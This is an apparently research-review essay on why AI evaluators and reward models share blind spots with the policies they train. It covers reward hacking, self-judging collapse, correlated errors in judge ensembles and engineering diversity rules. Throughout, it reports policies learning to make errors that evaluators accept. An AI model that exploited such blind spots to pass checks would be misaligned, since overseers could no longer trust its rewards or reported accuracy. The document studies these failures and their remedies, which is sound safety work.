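The reference models come from three families, but they may also share blind spots. An error counts only if all three reject it, so the figures leave out any error that even one of them misses. The models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but this is weak evidence about errors that a policy learned to make because evaluators accept them. Zhou's policy produced errors that passed three families at once, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the same problem here. The true shares of wrong credits are therefore probably higher than the measured ones.

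Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with newer Qwen3 policies. They trained against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. For the largest policy on medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because the two would then move together. Claude's own errors could still have changed as the policy's answers did.

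Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. On scientific questions, this raised the score Claude gave the largest policy late in training by six or seven points. The same shortcut no longer earned a reward every time. Similarly, the policies in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* failed to exploit an evaluator that accepted their errors only half the time.

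A better evaluator can't correct a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions against the strong evaluator. The three reference models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Every evaluator that follows such a rubric has the same blind spot, as every team in the PODS experiment did when the specification was unclear.

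### When the policy judges itself

The policy and evaluator overlap most when they are one model that keeps changing, as in DeepSeek-V4's training on tasks that are hard to verify. Each update then moves the policy's errors into the evaluator's blind spots and can also enlarge those blind spots, because it changes the network that will judge the next round.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the second effect by comparing a self-judge that changed with the policy to one that stayed frozen. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers and used GPT-5's verdicts as the reference. In the first round, they altered some of the model's judgments to control how often they agreed with GPT-5's. Both versions learned from the same altered judgments, so they were equally good after that round. In the next two rounds,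 one version judged its new answers with its current weights, and the other used a copy of the original model.

| Agreement with GPT-5 in the first round | Later loss with a changing judge, in percentage points | Later loss with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 1.6 | at most 0.1 |
| 72.1% | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| 67.8% | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| 17.0% | 48.8 | 6.0 |

The initial errors did harm under either judge, but they compounded only when the judge changed too. Both judges started from the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of continuing to share weights during training. It doesn't show that a judge that started from a different network would have done better than the frozen copy.

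A model can improve when trained on its own judgments, even as those judgments change during training. With its judgments left unaltered, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers, and its share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, also with unaltered judgments, started with 71.8% agreement, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Self-judging seems to work when the model already judges its own answers well, and how accurate it must be differs between models and tasks.

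Freezing the judge only partly protects against this, because a policy can still learn to exploit a fixed judge, as Wang's policy did. Gupta and Joshi also describe a case where freezing seemed to hurt. The reward in that case was the model's confidence in its own answers. A policy began to exploit a frozen version of this reward near step 100, while the version that changed with the policy lasted the full 150 steps. However, longer runs elsewhere collapsed with that version too.

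Some developers avoid a separate judging step and reward each answer for matching the one the policy gives most often. This can work well at first. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly get no reward. Training makes the policy's answers more alike, so more wrong answers match the wrong majority and are rewarded. In a run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

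In an even more direct case of shared error from the same survey, researchers replaced the reference answers in a maths training set with the model's own wrong answers, so that training rewarded its mistakes. Accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct references when 10% of the answers were replaced, and 9.8 points lower when all were. The drop is smaller than one might expect, perhaps because about a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

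*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift in robot and driving systems whose evaluators learn from the policies' own attempts. In one round, a robot's evaluator accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes. A driving evaluator's false-positive rate rose from 16% to 38% in a city outside the training data. The driving evaluator overstated the first round's improvement by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it learned from its own preferences, and by 0.045 when it learned from true scores. Part of the remaining error came from the change of city, which more accurate scores for the familiar cities could not have corrected.

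## What several evaluators add to one

One evaluator may catch an error that another misses, so a developer can have several evaluators score each answer and combine their verdicts. Such a group is called an ensemble, or a panel if its members vote. As with separately written programs, the gain would be large if the errors were independent. Nine judges that are each right on 68% of yes-or-no questions would then be right on about 87% by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a large enough panel would almost never be wrong if its voters were independent and each right more often than not.

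How much an ensemble of evaluators adds depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Evaluators don't err independently, and neither did the AI-written programs whose votes achieved less than half of the expected gain.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k evaluators give scores whose errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation φ. The error of their average score then has variance

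(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

If the errors were independent, n evaluators would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators that would do as well:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. When φ is 0, every vote counts in full, and when φ is 1, the panel is worth one vote. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so with a correlation of 0.25, a panel of any size is worth at most four independent votes.

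Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label served as the right answer. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

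9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes.

At that correlation, no panel could exceed about 2.6 votes. Panels of five judges already averaged 1.96, so the last four judges beyond those five added only about a fifth of a vote.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a simulated panel whose members kept their own error rates but erred independently.

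| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulation on the first three datasets and 7 points short on RewardBench. It tied with its best member once and scored below it three times. Comparing the panel with its best member is a little unfair, because nobody can identify the best judge without the right answers. The average judge scored 67.5% on the main dataset, so using the whole panel instead of a randomly chosen judge would have gained a developer 4.5 points on average. But three judges of that accuracy with independent errors would have reached at least 75%.

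Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items of the main dataset, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Giving more weight to better judges hardly helped. Of the methods that worked consistently, the best closed 11% of the shortfall on one dataset and less on the others.

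Kohli also checked whether hard items explained the shortfall, measuring difficulty by how much the hundred people disagreed. On the main dataset, difficulty explained 6.8% of it, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This doesn't rule difficulty out, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' own answers, most of the correlation between models disappeared. Some of the shared errors are debatable. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 items, but fewer than half of the people had chosen that label on 22 of them. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The reason errors fall on the same items makes little difference to a developer who wants them to cancel.

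Models from different developers still made correlated errors. The correlation was only 0.047 higher between models from the same developer, and the most correlated pair came from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60).

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with a larger panel. They asked seven models from seven developers whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as a laptop stand being silver. Each model was run with three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within families, which here means between prompts on the same model, and 0.34 across families, almost two thirds as high. Over all pairs it was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

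This panel did beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. Three models with one prompt each also beat one model with three prompts, by 91.8% to 89.9%. However, the reference labels favoured the panel. Scarinci and colleagues started from automatically generated labels and accepted without further review the 88.9% that matched the panel's majority. Their audit of 400 of the accepted labels implies that about 2% of all the labels are wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting those labels could erase the panel's lead, but only if the best single judge was right on about three quarters of them.

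### Ensembles of reward models

When a panel grades a fixed set of answers, no policy is learning what the panel accepts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles of reward models with policies trained against them. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times on the same collection of web text, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. Some ensembles combined five reward models with different pretraining, and others combined five that differed only in fine-tuning.

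Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more. Given 16 summaries of a post, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Different pretraining also improved ensembles. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90.0% for one whose members differed in pretraining.

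Even the more diverse ensembles kept the errors that all their members made. Policies trained for helpfulness against these ensembles wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers people preferred were lists. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages. Those rewarded for factual consistency left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about outputs near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but that training the policy moves its outputs far from that boundary, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction.

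Changing the random seed adds only mild diversity, since all the members still learned from the same text and the same preferences. Reward models trained on different data might have shared fewer errors.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what averaging can and can't achieve. Their result is easiest to follow if each reward model's score has three parts:

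rᵢ = r* + b + uᵢ.

Here r* is the answer's true quality, b is a bias common to all the reward models, and uᵢ is the error particular to reward model i, which averages out over many models. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the average score approaches that of a policy trained on r* + b. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so quadrupling n halves it. If b is zero for every answer, the policy's quality approaches the best that training could achieve. If b favours some answers over others, its quality approaches that of a policy that has fully learned the bias.

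An error that every reward model shares can do a lot of harm. Ideally, training with a penalty for straying from the starting model multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If every reward model overrates one kind of wrong answer by one point and λ is 0.5, that answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to other answers, and adding more reward models with the same error doesn't change this.

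The favourable half of the theorem therefore holds only if the reward models are right on average about every answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but the lists and copied passages in the earlier work suggest that real reward models fail this condition.

A developer also cannot find b by looking for disagreement within the ensemble. If every evaluator scores one answer a point higher than another, the first may be a point better, or the two may be equally good and every evaluator may overrate the first by a point. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Evaluators can also disagree widely when their average is accurate, so the amount of disagreement is not a reliable measure of the average's error.

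Afrin and Shihab also limit how far selection can exploit an ensemble's errors. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers and the errors follow a bell curve, the score overstates the answer's quality on average by at most

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. (This leaves out any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally.) Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.391 would divide v by 2.18. They could then choose among about 420 answers before the limit reached its value for one evaluator choosing among 16. Nine independent evaluators could choose among 69 billion.

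### Three families that must all agree

The strictest way to combine evaluators is to accept only what all of them accept. Zhou tested this with Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on answers from the Qwen policy that had trained on its own judgments. The table shows the share of wrong answers that passed all three. It also shows the product of the three evaluators' false-positive rates, which is the share expected if their errors were independent, and the rate for Llama alone, the strictest of the three, which the ensemble can't exceed.

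| Wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 24% | 47% |
| By all three evaluators | 44% | 55% |
| By Llama alone | 48% | 57% |

Before training, correlation between the evaluators nearly doubled the share of errors that passed. After training, it raised the share by only about a sixth, and the main problem was that each evaluator accepted so many errors on its own. Independent evaluators with the same individual acceptance rates would still have passed almost half of the errors. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the ensemble passed an average of 65% of errors after training.

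The evaluators' errors overlapped nearly as much as they could both before and after training, with the excess over the independent rate at 83% of its maximum each time. The excess was smaller after training because each evaluator accepted so much that the maximum had fallen, not because the evaluators had become more independent.

The other two evaluators added very little to Llama. Before training, the ensemble and Llama alone both accepted 75% of right answers, and the ensemble caught only four more of every hundred errors than Llama did. After training, it caught fewer than two more. Ensembling helped more on programs written by an untrained policy. Two Qwen models and a Gemma model unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, while the strictest of them alone accepted 26%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only 7%.

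### Whether a different voting rule would help

Zhou argues that no sensible voting rule could have solved the problem. In the proof, each wrong answer has a plausibility s, and evaluator i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises. For a given s, the evaluators decide independently. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with plausibility in place of difficulty, so the evaluators accept the same wrong answers more often than you would expect from multiplying their individual acceptance rates.

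A voting rule is monotone if changing one vote from "reject" to "accept" can never turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. Majority voting and unanimity both qualify. Any monotone rule that accepts unanimously approved answers satisfies

P(ensemble accepts, given s) ≥ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₖ(s),

because the right-hand side is the probability that all the evaluators accept. The left-hand side also never falls as s rises. If a policy makes its errors more plausible, then, the ensemble can't catch more of them. And if every evaluator is nearly certain to accept the most plausible errors, so is the ensemble.

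Suppose three evaluators each accept 90% of plausible errors and 10% of implausible ones, and a policy makes equal numbers of both. If their decisions are independent within each type of error, an ensemble that requires all three to accept passes 36.5% of the errors, about three times the 12.5% expected if their decisions were independent overall. If training leaves only the plausible errors, the ensemble passes 73%, which matches the rate expected under independence because plausibility no longer varies. A majority vote would do worse, with its pass rate rising from 50% to 97%.

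The proof is sound, but it assumes that all evaluators respond to one scale of plausibility. Zhou found that any two of the three evaluators tended to accept the same errors after training, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. A shared scale would explain these correlations, but so would many other common causes. The rise in acceptance among evaluators that took no part in training is better evidence for the assumption.

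Wang's experiment, however, contradicts the assumption in its simple form. In one case, after a policy learned to fool the weakest Qwen evaluator, a Llama evaluator accepted fewer of the policy's errors than before. If both evaluators shared a single scale of plausibility, the errors could not have become more plausible to one and less plausible to the other. Some of what a policy learns must therefore appeal only to certain evaluators, and an ensemble can catch such errors.

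The proof also doesn't establish how high the ensemble's false-positive rate will go. If one evaluator never accepted more than 5% of errors, however plausible, an ensemble that requires unanimity wouldn't either. Zhou came close to this by making the evaluator commit to its own answer first. Qwen3 4B then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to solve the problem again and reject if unsure. With this method, the evaluator accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy, so plausibility matters much less. The method works only where a program can compare answers exactly.

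### Training against the ensemble itself

In the tests so far, the Qwen policy had trained only on its own judgments. Zhou also used the unanimous ensemble as the reward, so the policy had to satisfy all three evaluators at once. Over three runs, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. That model belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the three evaluators, so this doesn't show that an unrelated model would accept the errors.

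*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a similar result with four model families. The policy, another Qwen3 model, was trained on grade-school maths problems. The evaluators were the policy and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Each gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. With this average, one very low probability greatly reduces the reward. If three evaluators give 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%.

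Accuracy improved at first, so the ensemble's judgments were useful for a while. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened when the policy was the only evaluator. The ensemble made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy had settled on stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

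Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding three evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the setup in which the policy judged itself, and included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training problems. Accuracy then remained stable through long training. When they included the answer for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly.

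## What a diversity requirement would achieve

If adding more evaluators of the same kind does little, a regulator or a cautious developer might require an evaluator of a different kind. Reactor and aircraft engineers have worked under similar rules for decades, and those rules are a better guide to what to require than the phrase "an independent overseer."

### What nuclear regulators ask for

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail for the same reason. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to look for such failures in their designs. Digital systems made the problem more urgent. Engineers could usually assume that common failures in older analogue equipment came from slow processes such as corrosion, but a software fault can disable every copy of a program at once.

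Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a way to find where a reactor is vulnerable. It distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each by how much they help. The table gives the top and bottom of each ranking.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
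|---|---|---|
| Design | Another technology, such as analogue instead of digital | Another arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Another physical mechanism, such as injecting boron instead of inserting rods | Another response time |
| Human | Another company | Other testers or installers |
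| Signal | Another quantity, sensed by another physical effect | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Other algorithms and logic | Another programming language |

The equipment ranking suggests that regulating reward models by developer may not make them diverse. It places one manufacturer's two fundamentally different designs above two manufacturers' versions of the same design. Preckshot warns that a different manufacturer's name doesn't guarantee diversity, since two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board. The Google and Writer models that gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time may be an AI example of this.

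Preckshot also cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as evidence, though sparse, that different programmers too often make similar mistakes. So two digital systems from different manufacturers, on different equipment, count as diverse only if they also differ in software or in both function and signals. Diversity also doesn't guarantee quality, since a company with no experience of reactor protection may well produce a different system with many basic errors that an experienced company would have avoided.

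Reactor operators found the method hard to apply. Their analyses typically concluded that claiming human diversity carried the least regulatory uncertainty, although Preckshot considered its value the hardest to assess. In 2010, the NRC published *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* to settle how much diversity is enough. It describes three acceptable strategies, all based on technology: different technologies (analogue and digital), different approaches within one technology (a general-purpose processor and a programmable logic chip), and different architectures within one approach (two makes of processor). It also includes a tool for scoring diversity, but the NRC now tells its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that it shouldn't be the only justification for a design.

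That warning comes from the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which sets out how reviewers should assess digital systems. Applicants must work out what would happen if a hidden design defect disabled the system. They can then show that they have prevented the failure, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds too little risk to matter. If the risk is significant and no other measure is adequate, they must provide a diverse means of doing the same job or a different one that keeps the plant safe. An operator with a manual control can be enough. (The NRC continues to work on the subject. The drafts of the NRC's *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026) came out in March.)

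An applicant who relies on diversity inside the digital system has to meet stricter conditions. The diverse parts can't share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure would defeat the safety function. They also can't share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. A comparable list of things a policy and its reward model couldn't share would include pretraining data, preference data and any model that wrote their training text.

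The NRC also accepts testing as an alternative to diversity, but only for systems simple enough to test on every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so no developer could test them all.

### The beta factor

Hardware engineers put a number on common-cause failure. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses a beta factor, which is the share of a channel's failures that a common cause also inflicts on the other channels. If each of two channels fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

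βp + (1 − β)²p²,

which has the same form as Bishop's later formula for pairs of programs. With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the pair fails about once in 20,000 demands, instead of once in a million if the channels were independent.

Engineers choose β with a checklist that covers factors such as physical separation, diversity, staff training and the environment. For logic equipment, β ranges from 0.5% for a good total score to 5% for a poor one. For sensors and actuators, it ranges from 1% to 10%. These values come from engineering judgement as well as data, and the method applies only to hardware. The standard has no comparable table for design faults in software.

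For a policy and its evaluator, the quantity closest to β is the false-positive rate, the share of the policy's errors that the evaluator accepts. Wang's evaluators had rates between 16% and 54% before training, far above every value in the hardware table. If an evaluator accepts 22% of errors, undetected errors are at most 4.5 times rarer than the policy's errors, however rarely the policy errs. The comparison with hardware somewhat overstates the effect of common causes, because a false-positive rate also includes ordinary inaccuracy. A diversity rule can remove only the part due to common causes.

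### Dissimilar channels in aircraft and reactors

Airbus's electronic flight controls use pairs of computers with different software. In Bishop's description, one computer in a pair monitors the other, and the pair shuts itself down if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. On the A320, two types of flight-control computer come from different manufacturers and use different processors.

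CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two computerised shutdown systems that run different software and stop the reaction in different ways. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Either can stop the reaction alone, so the design needs no voter to reconcile the two computers' outputs. A mistake in the design of the rods would not affect the liquid system, whereas two separately written programs that both controlled the rods would not protect against that mistake.

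A pair that stops whenever its members disagree is also safer than a majority vote of three. If each program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two of three are faulty is 2.8%, while the chance that both members of a pair are faulty is 1%. However, the pair raises more false alarms, and the design works only if stopping is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Airbus needs further pairs. Training a policy is more like running a reactor, which can stop safely. A developer can discard any answer on which two evaluators disagree and lose only some training data, although the discarded answers will probably come disproportionately from hard problems.

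Bishop favours this kind of functional diversity where it is available, because separately written programs can conform perfectly to a wrong specification. He considers N-version programming a reasonable choice in railway signalling, where engineers understand the requirements well and have few alternative mechanisms.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Pairing a complicated channel with a very simple one has another advantage, which Littlewood and Rushby worked out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Channel A is an ordinary complex system that fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple, and its makers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults at all. Let p_B be the probability that it contains any. If either channel can make the system safe, then

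P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This calculation multiplies A's failure rate, p_A, by the probability that B contains a fault. Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited the multiplication of two failure rates, but that objection doesn't apply here. Whether B fails can depend on how hard the input is, while the presence of a fault in B is the same for every input. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, at worst it fails whenever A does, and the system then fails with probability p_A. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives the product. With p_A at one in 1,000 and a 1% chance that B has a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

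Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood the requirements, both channels could be wrong. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability C to such a mistake and assume that it always makes the system fail. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. In the example, even a C of one in 10,000 would be ten times the product, so the quality of the requirements would matter more than further work on either channel.

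A learned reward model can't plausibly be a channel B, because it has billions of parameters and every evaluator with published error rates makes mistakes. The small core of a proof checker and a program that compares a number with a known answer are much better candidates. For a formal proof, C is mostly the chance that someone translated the problem into formal language incorrectly, in which case the checker will correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

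### Requiring another developer's model

The simplest rule for reward models would require the evaluator to come from a different developer than the policy. An inspector could check this quickly. The rule would prevent the same weights from serving as both policy and evaluator, and it should reduce errors that come from one company's data and instruction training. The best evidence for it comes from Jin and colleagues, whose medical evaluators were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models.

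The rule would still allow two models with similar architectures that had learned from much of the same web text. In Preckshot's ranking, this is close to having two manufacturers make the same design. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairing a model with one from another family made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. After Zhou trained a policy on its own judgments, evaluators from two other developers accepted its errors more often.

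An unrelated evaluator also has to be about as good as the one it replaces. Suppose a related evaluator accepts 40% of the policy's errors, and 10 percentage points of that are due to its relationship with the policy. Replacing it helps only if the new evaluator accepts less than 40%. Wang's evaluators differed by much more than 10 points, so a poor replacement could easily accept more errors than the related evaluator did, despite its different lineage.

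The larger harm is to the policy's training. In training runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models that started from a different model than the policy did often failed to improve it, even when they topped the benchmark. Nearly all reward models from the policy's own lineage worked about equally well once they were moderately accurate, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The gap remained when the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point was weakened. Performance also fell, though by less, when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the policy.

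This result is only indirect evidence about a developer rule. The runs left out most other developers' models, which split text into tokens differently, and even the mismatched models descended from the same pretrained Llama as the policy. A less closely related evaluator might do even worse. The mismatched reward models may also just not have been trained on enough text like the policy's, in which case some further training on the policy's answers could help. Malik and colleagues don't test this. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model, which is the opposite of what a diversity rule would require.

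A regulator couldn't compensate by demanding a high accuracy score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports an experiment in which four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families were each trained against 13 reward models. For every policy, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and it was sometimes negative. A revised accuracy measure, which ignores errors unlikely to affect training, usually did better but also stayed below 0.4. The improvement is itself an estimate, because another reward model stood in for the true quality of the answers. A reward model's value depends on the policy it trains, so a certificate issued without reference to that policy would provide little information about that value.

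### Requiring different training data

A rule about training data would address the cause of many shared errors more directly. If both models learned a misconception from the same web pages, an evaluator trained on other pages might not have it. Such a rule would also cover two companies' models that share data but not weights.

There is little evidence on what a diversity requirement would achieve, because few researchers can afford to pretrain large models to test one. Separate pretraining improved Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, but the members differed only in their random seed and still shared errors such as rewarding lists. One likely source of these errors is the preference data that all the members learned from, which a rule about pretraining data wouldn't change.

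Preference data would therefore need a separate rule. Requiring different prompts could weaken the reward model, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worse when their training prompts differed from the policy's. A developer could keep the prompts and hire different people to judge the answers, but they can still share a bias, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have done when they rewarded copying.

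A diversity requirement would be hard to enforce. Developers seldom publish their training data, and much of it comes from the public web or from other language models, so two datasets that look separate could contain text by the same model. Pretraining a second model of similar ability would also cost about as much as pretraining the first, and a much weaker model would be a worse evaluator for reasons unrelated to its data. Of the rules considered here, this is the most promising way to address a shared misconception, but it has the least evidence behind it.

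### Limiting joint error directly

Nuclear regulators judge diversity by comparing designs because reactor protection systems fail too rarely for anyone to count joint failures. Language models fail often enough for a regulator to count the policy errors that an evaluator misses. The regulator could therefore let the developer choose the evaluator and set a limit on how many errors go undetected, whatever their cause.

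The developer would need tasks with known answers that neither model had trained on. Zhou calls a check against such answers a hidden anchor, because the evaluator never sees them and training never uses them. Zhou found that policies and tasks with a larger share of undetected errors among their answers before training later developed a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy. That share was about 0.51 for the Qwen policy that ended with the large gap. A Llama policy that judged itself started with a false-positive rate of only 0.13, and its gap grew less.

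The limit should apply to undetected errors as a share of all answers. A limit on the false-positive rate alone can penalise a policy for improving, as it would have done to the policy in the earlier example that unlearned its misreadings but kept its arithmetic slips.

Showing that an evaluator rarely accepts a policy's errors takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of them, a developer must test it on about 300 errors and find that it accepts none. If the policy errs on 2% of its answers, finding 300 errors means checking about 15,000 answers. For a limit of 10%, 29 errors would be enough, again with none accepted.

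The developer would also have to repeat the measurement during training. The share of errors that even the most accurate of Wang's evaluators accepted almost tripled during training, so it could have passed an early inspection and failed a later one. And if developers choose between training runs by their scores on the hidden tasks, those scores will gradually become a target themselves.

A measured limit can't cover work nobody has the answers for, which is where developers rely on reward models most. Results on mathematics problems may not carry over to medical advice or long research reports. A few thousand test cases also won't reveal even a serious error if it occurs once in a million answers. For errors this rare, AI developers, like reactor designers, have to argue from how the checks work.

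### Requiring a different kind of evidence

The equivalent of CANDU's two shutdown mechanisms is an overseer that has evidence about an answer that the policy's text can't influence. Running a program is the clearest way to get such evidence. When Zhou had evaluators read programs by a small Qwen model without running them, that same model accepted 45% of the wrong ones, a larger Qwen model 26%, and a Gemma model 60%. Unit tests caught the wrong programs regardless of how the code looked, because tests check what a program does.

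Tests have gaps too, because they check only the inputs their writers thought of. These gaps differ from problem to problem, and the policy in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* didn't learn to exploit them. By contrast, a learned evaluator's bias toward confident or familiar phrasing can affect its scores on every prompt.

Proof checkers offer stronger protection where a problem has a formal statement, though most of the effort goes into writing that statement correctly. Human experts can judge almost anything, including whether a formal statement captures the original question, but they are slow and expensive, and they read the same persuasive text as a reward model. Zhou cites 2025 work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. An expert who reruns an analysis or looks up a source provides a different kind of evidence,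 and much more of it, than one who only reads the answer.

This kind of rule has the best support from both engineering practice and experiments with language models. It would also change the least, because developers such as DeepSeek already use tests and answer checks where they can. It would mainly affect tasks where such a check is possible but costs more than asking a model.

### Making the evaluator answer first

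One remedy changes the evaluator's procedure but keeps the same model. Zhou cut the share of wrong answers that Qwen3 4B accepted from 71.9% to 1.2% by making it write down its own answer before using the policy's, which it could see throughout. A Llama evaluator that followed the same procedure accepted 3.5%.

Since the evaluator accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when its own is wrong too. So

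false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (evaluator's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong).

Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, which puts the ceiling at about 7%. The 1.2% is lower because two wrong answers don't always match. The evaluator that Zhou only told to solve the problem again was at ten times the ceiling, so it can't have been solving the problems independently, and seeing a proposed answer had influenced its verdict.

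The procedure also stayed reliable when used as a reward. Zhou trained the policy again, this time with an evaluator that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this evaluator accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy hardly changed, so the new reward prevented the harm without teaching the policy much. In a further test, an ordinary Qwen evaluator accepted 62% of the errors a Gemma policy had learned in one run and 64% in another. When the same Qwen evaluator had to solve the problems first, it accepted 0.5% and 1%.

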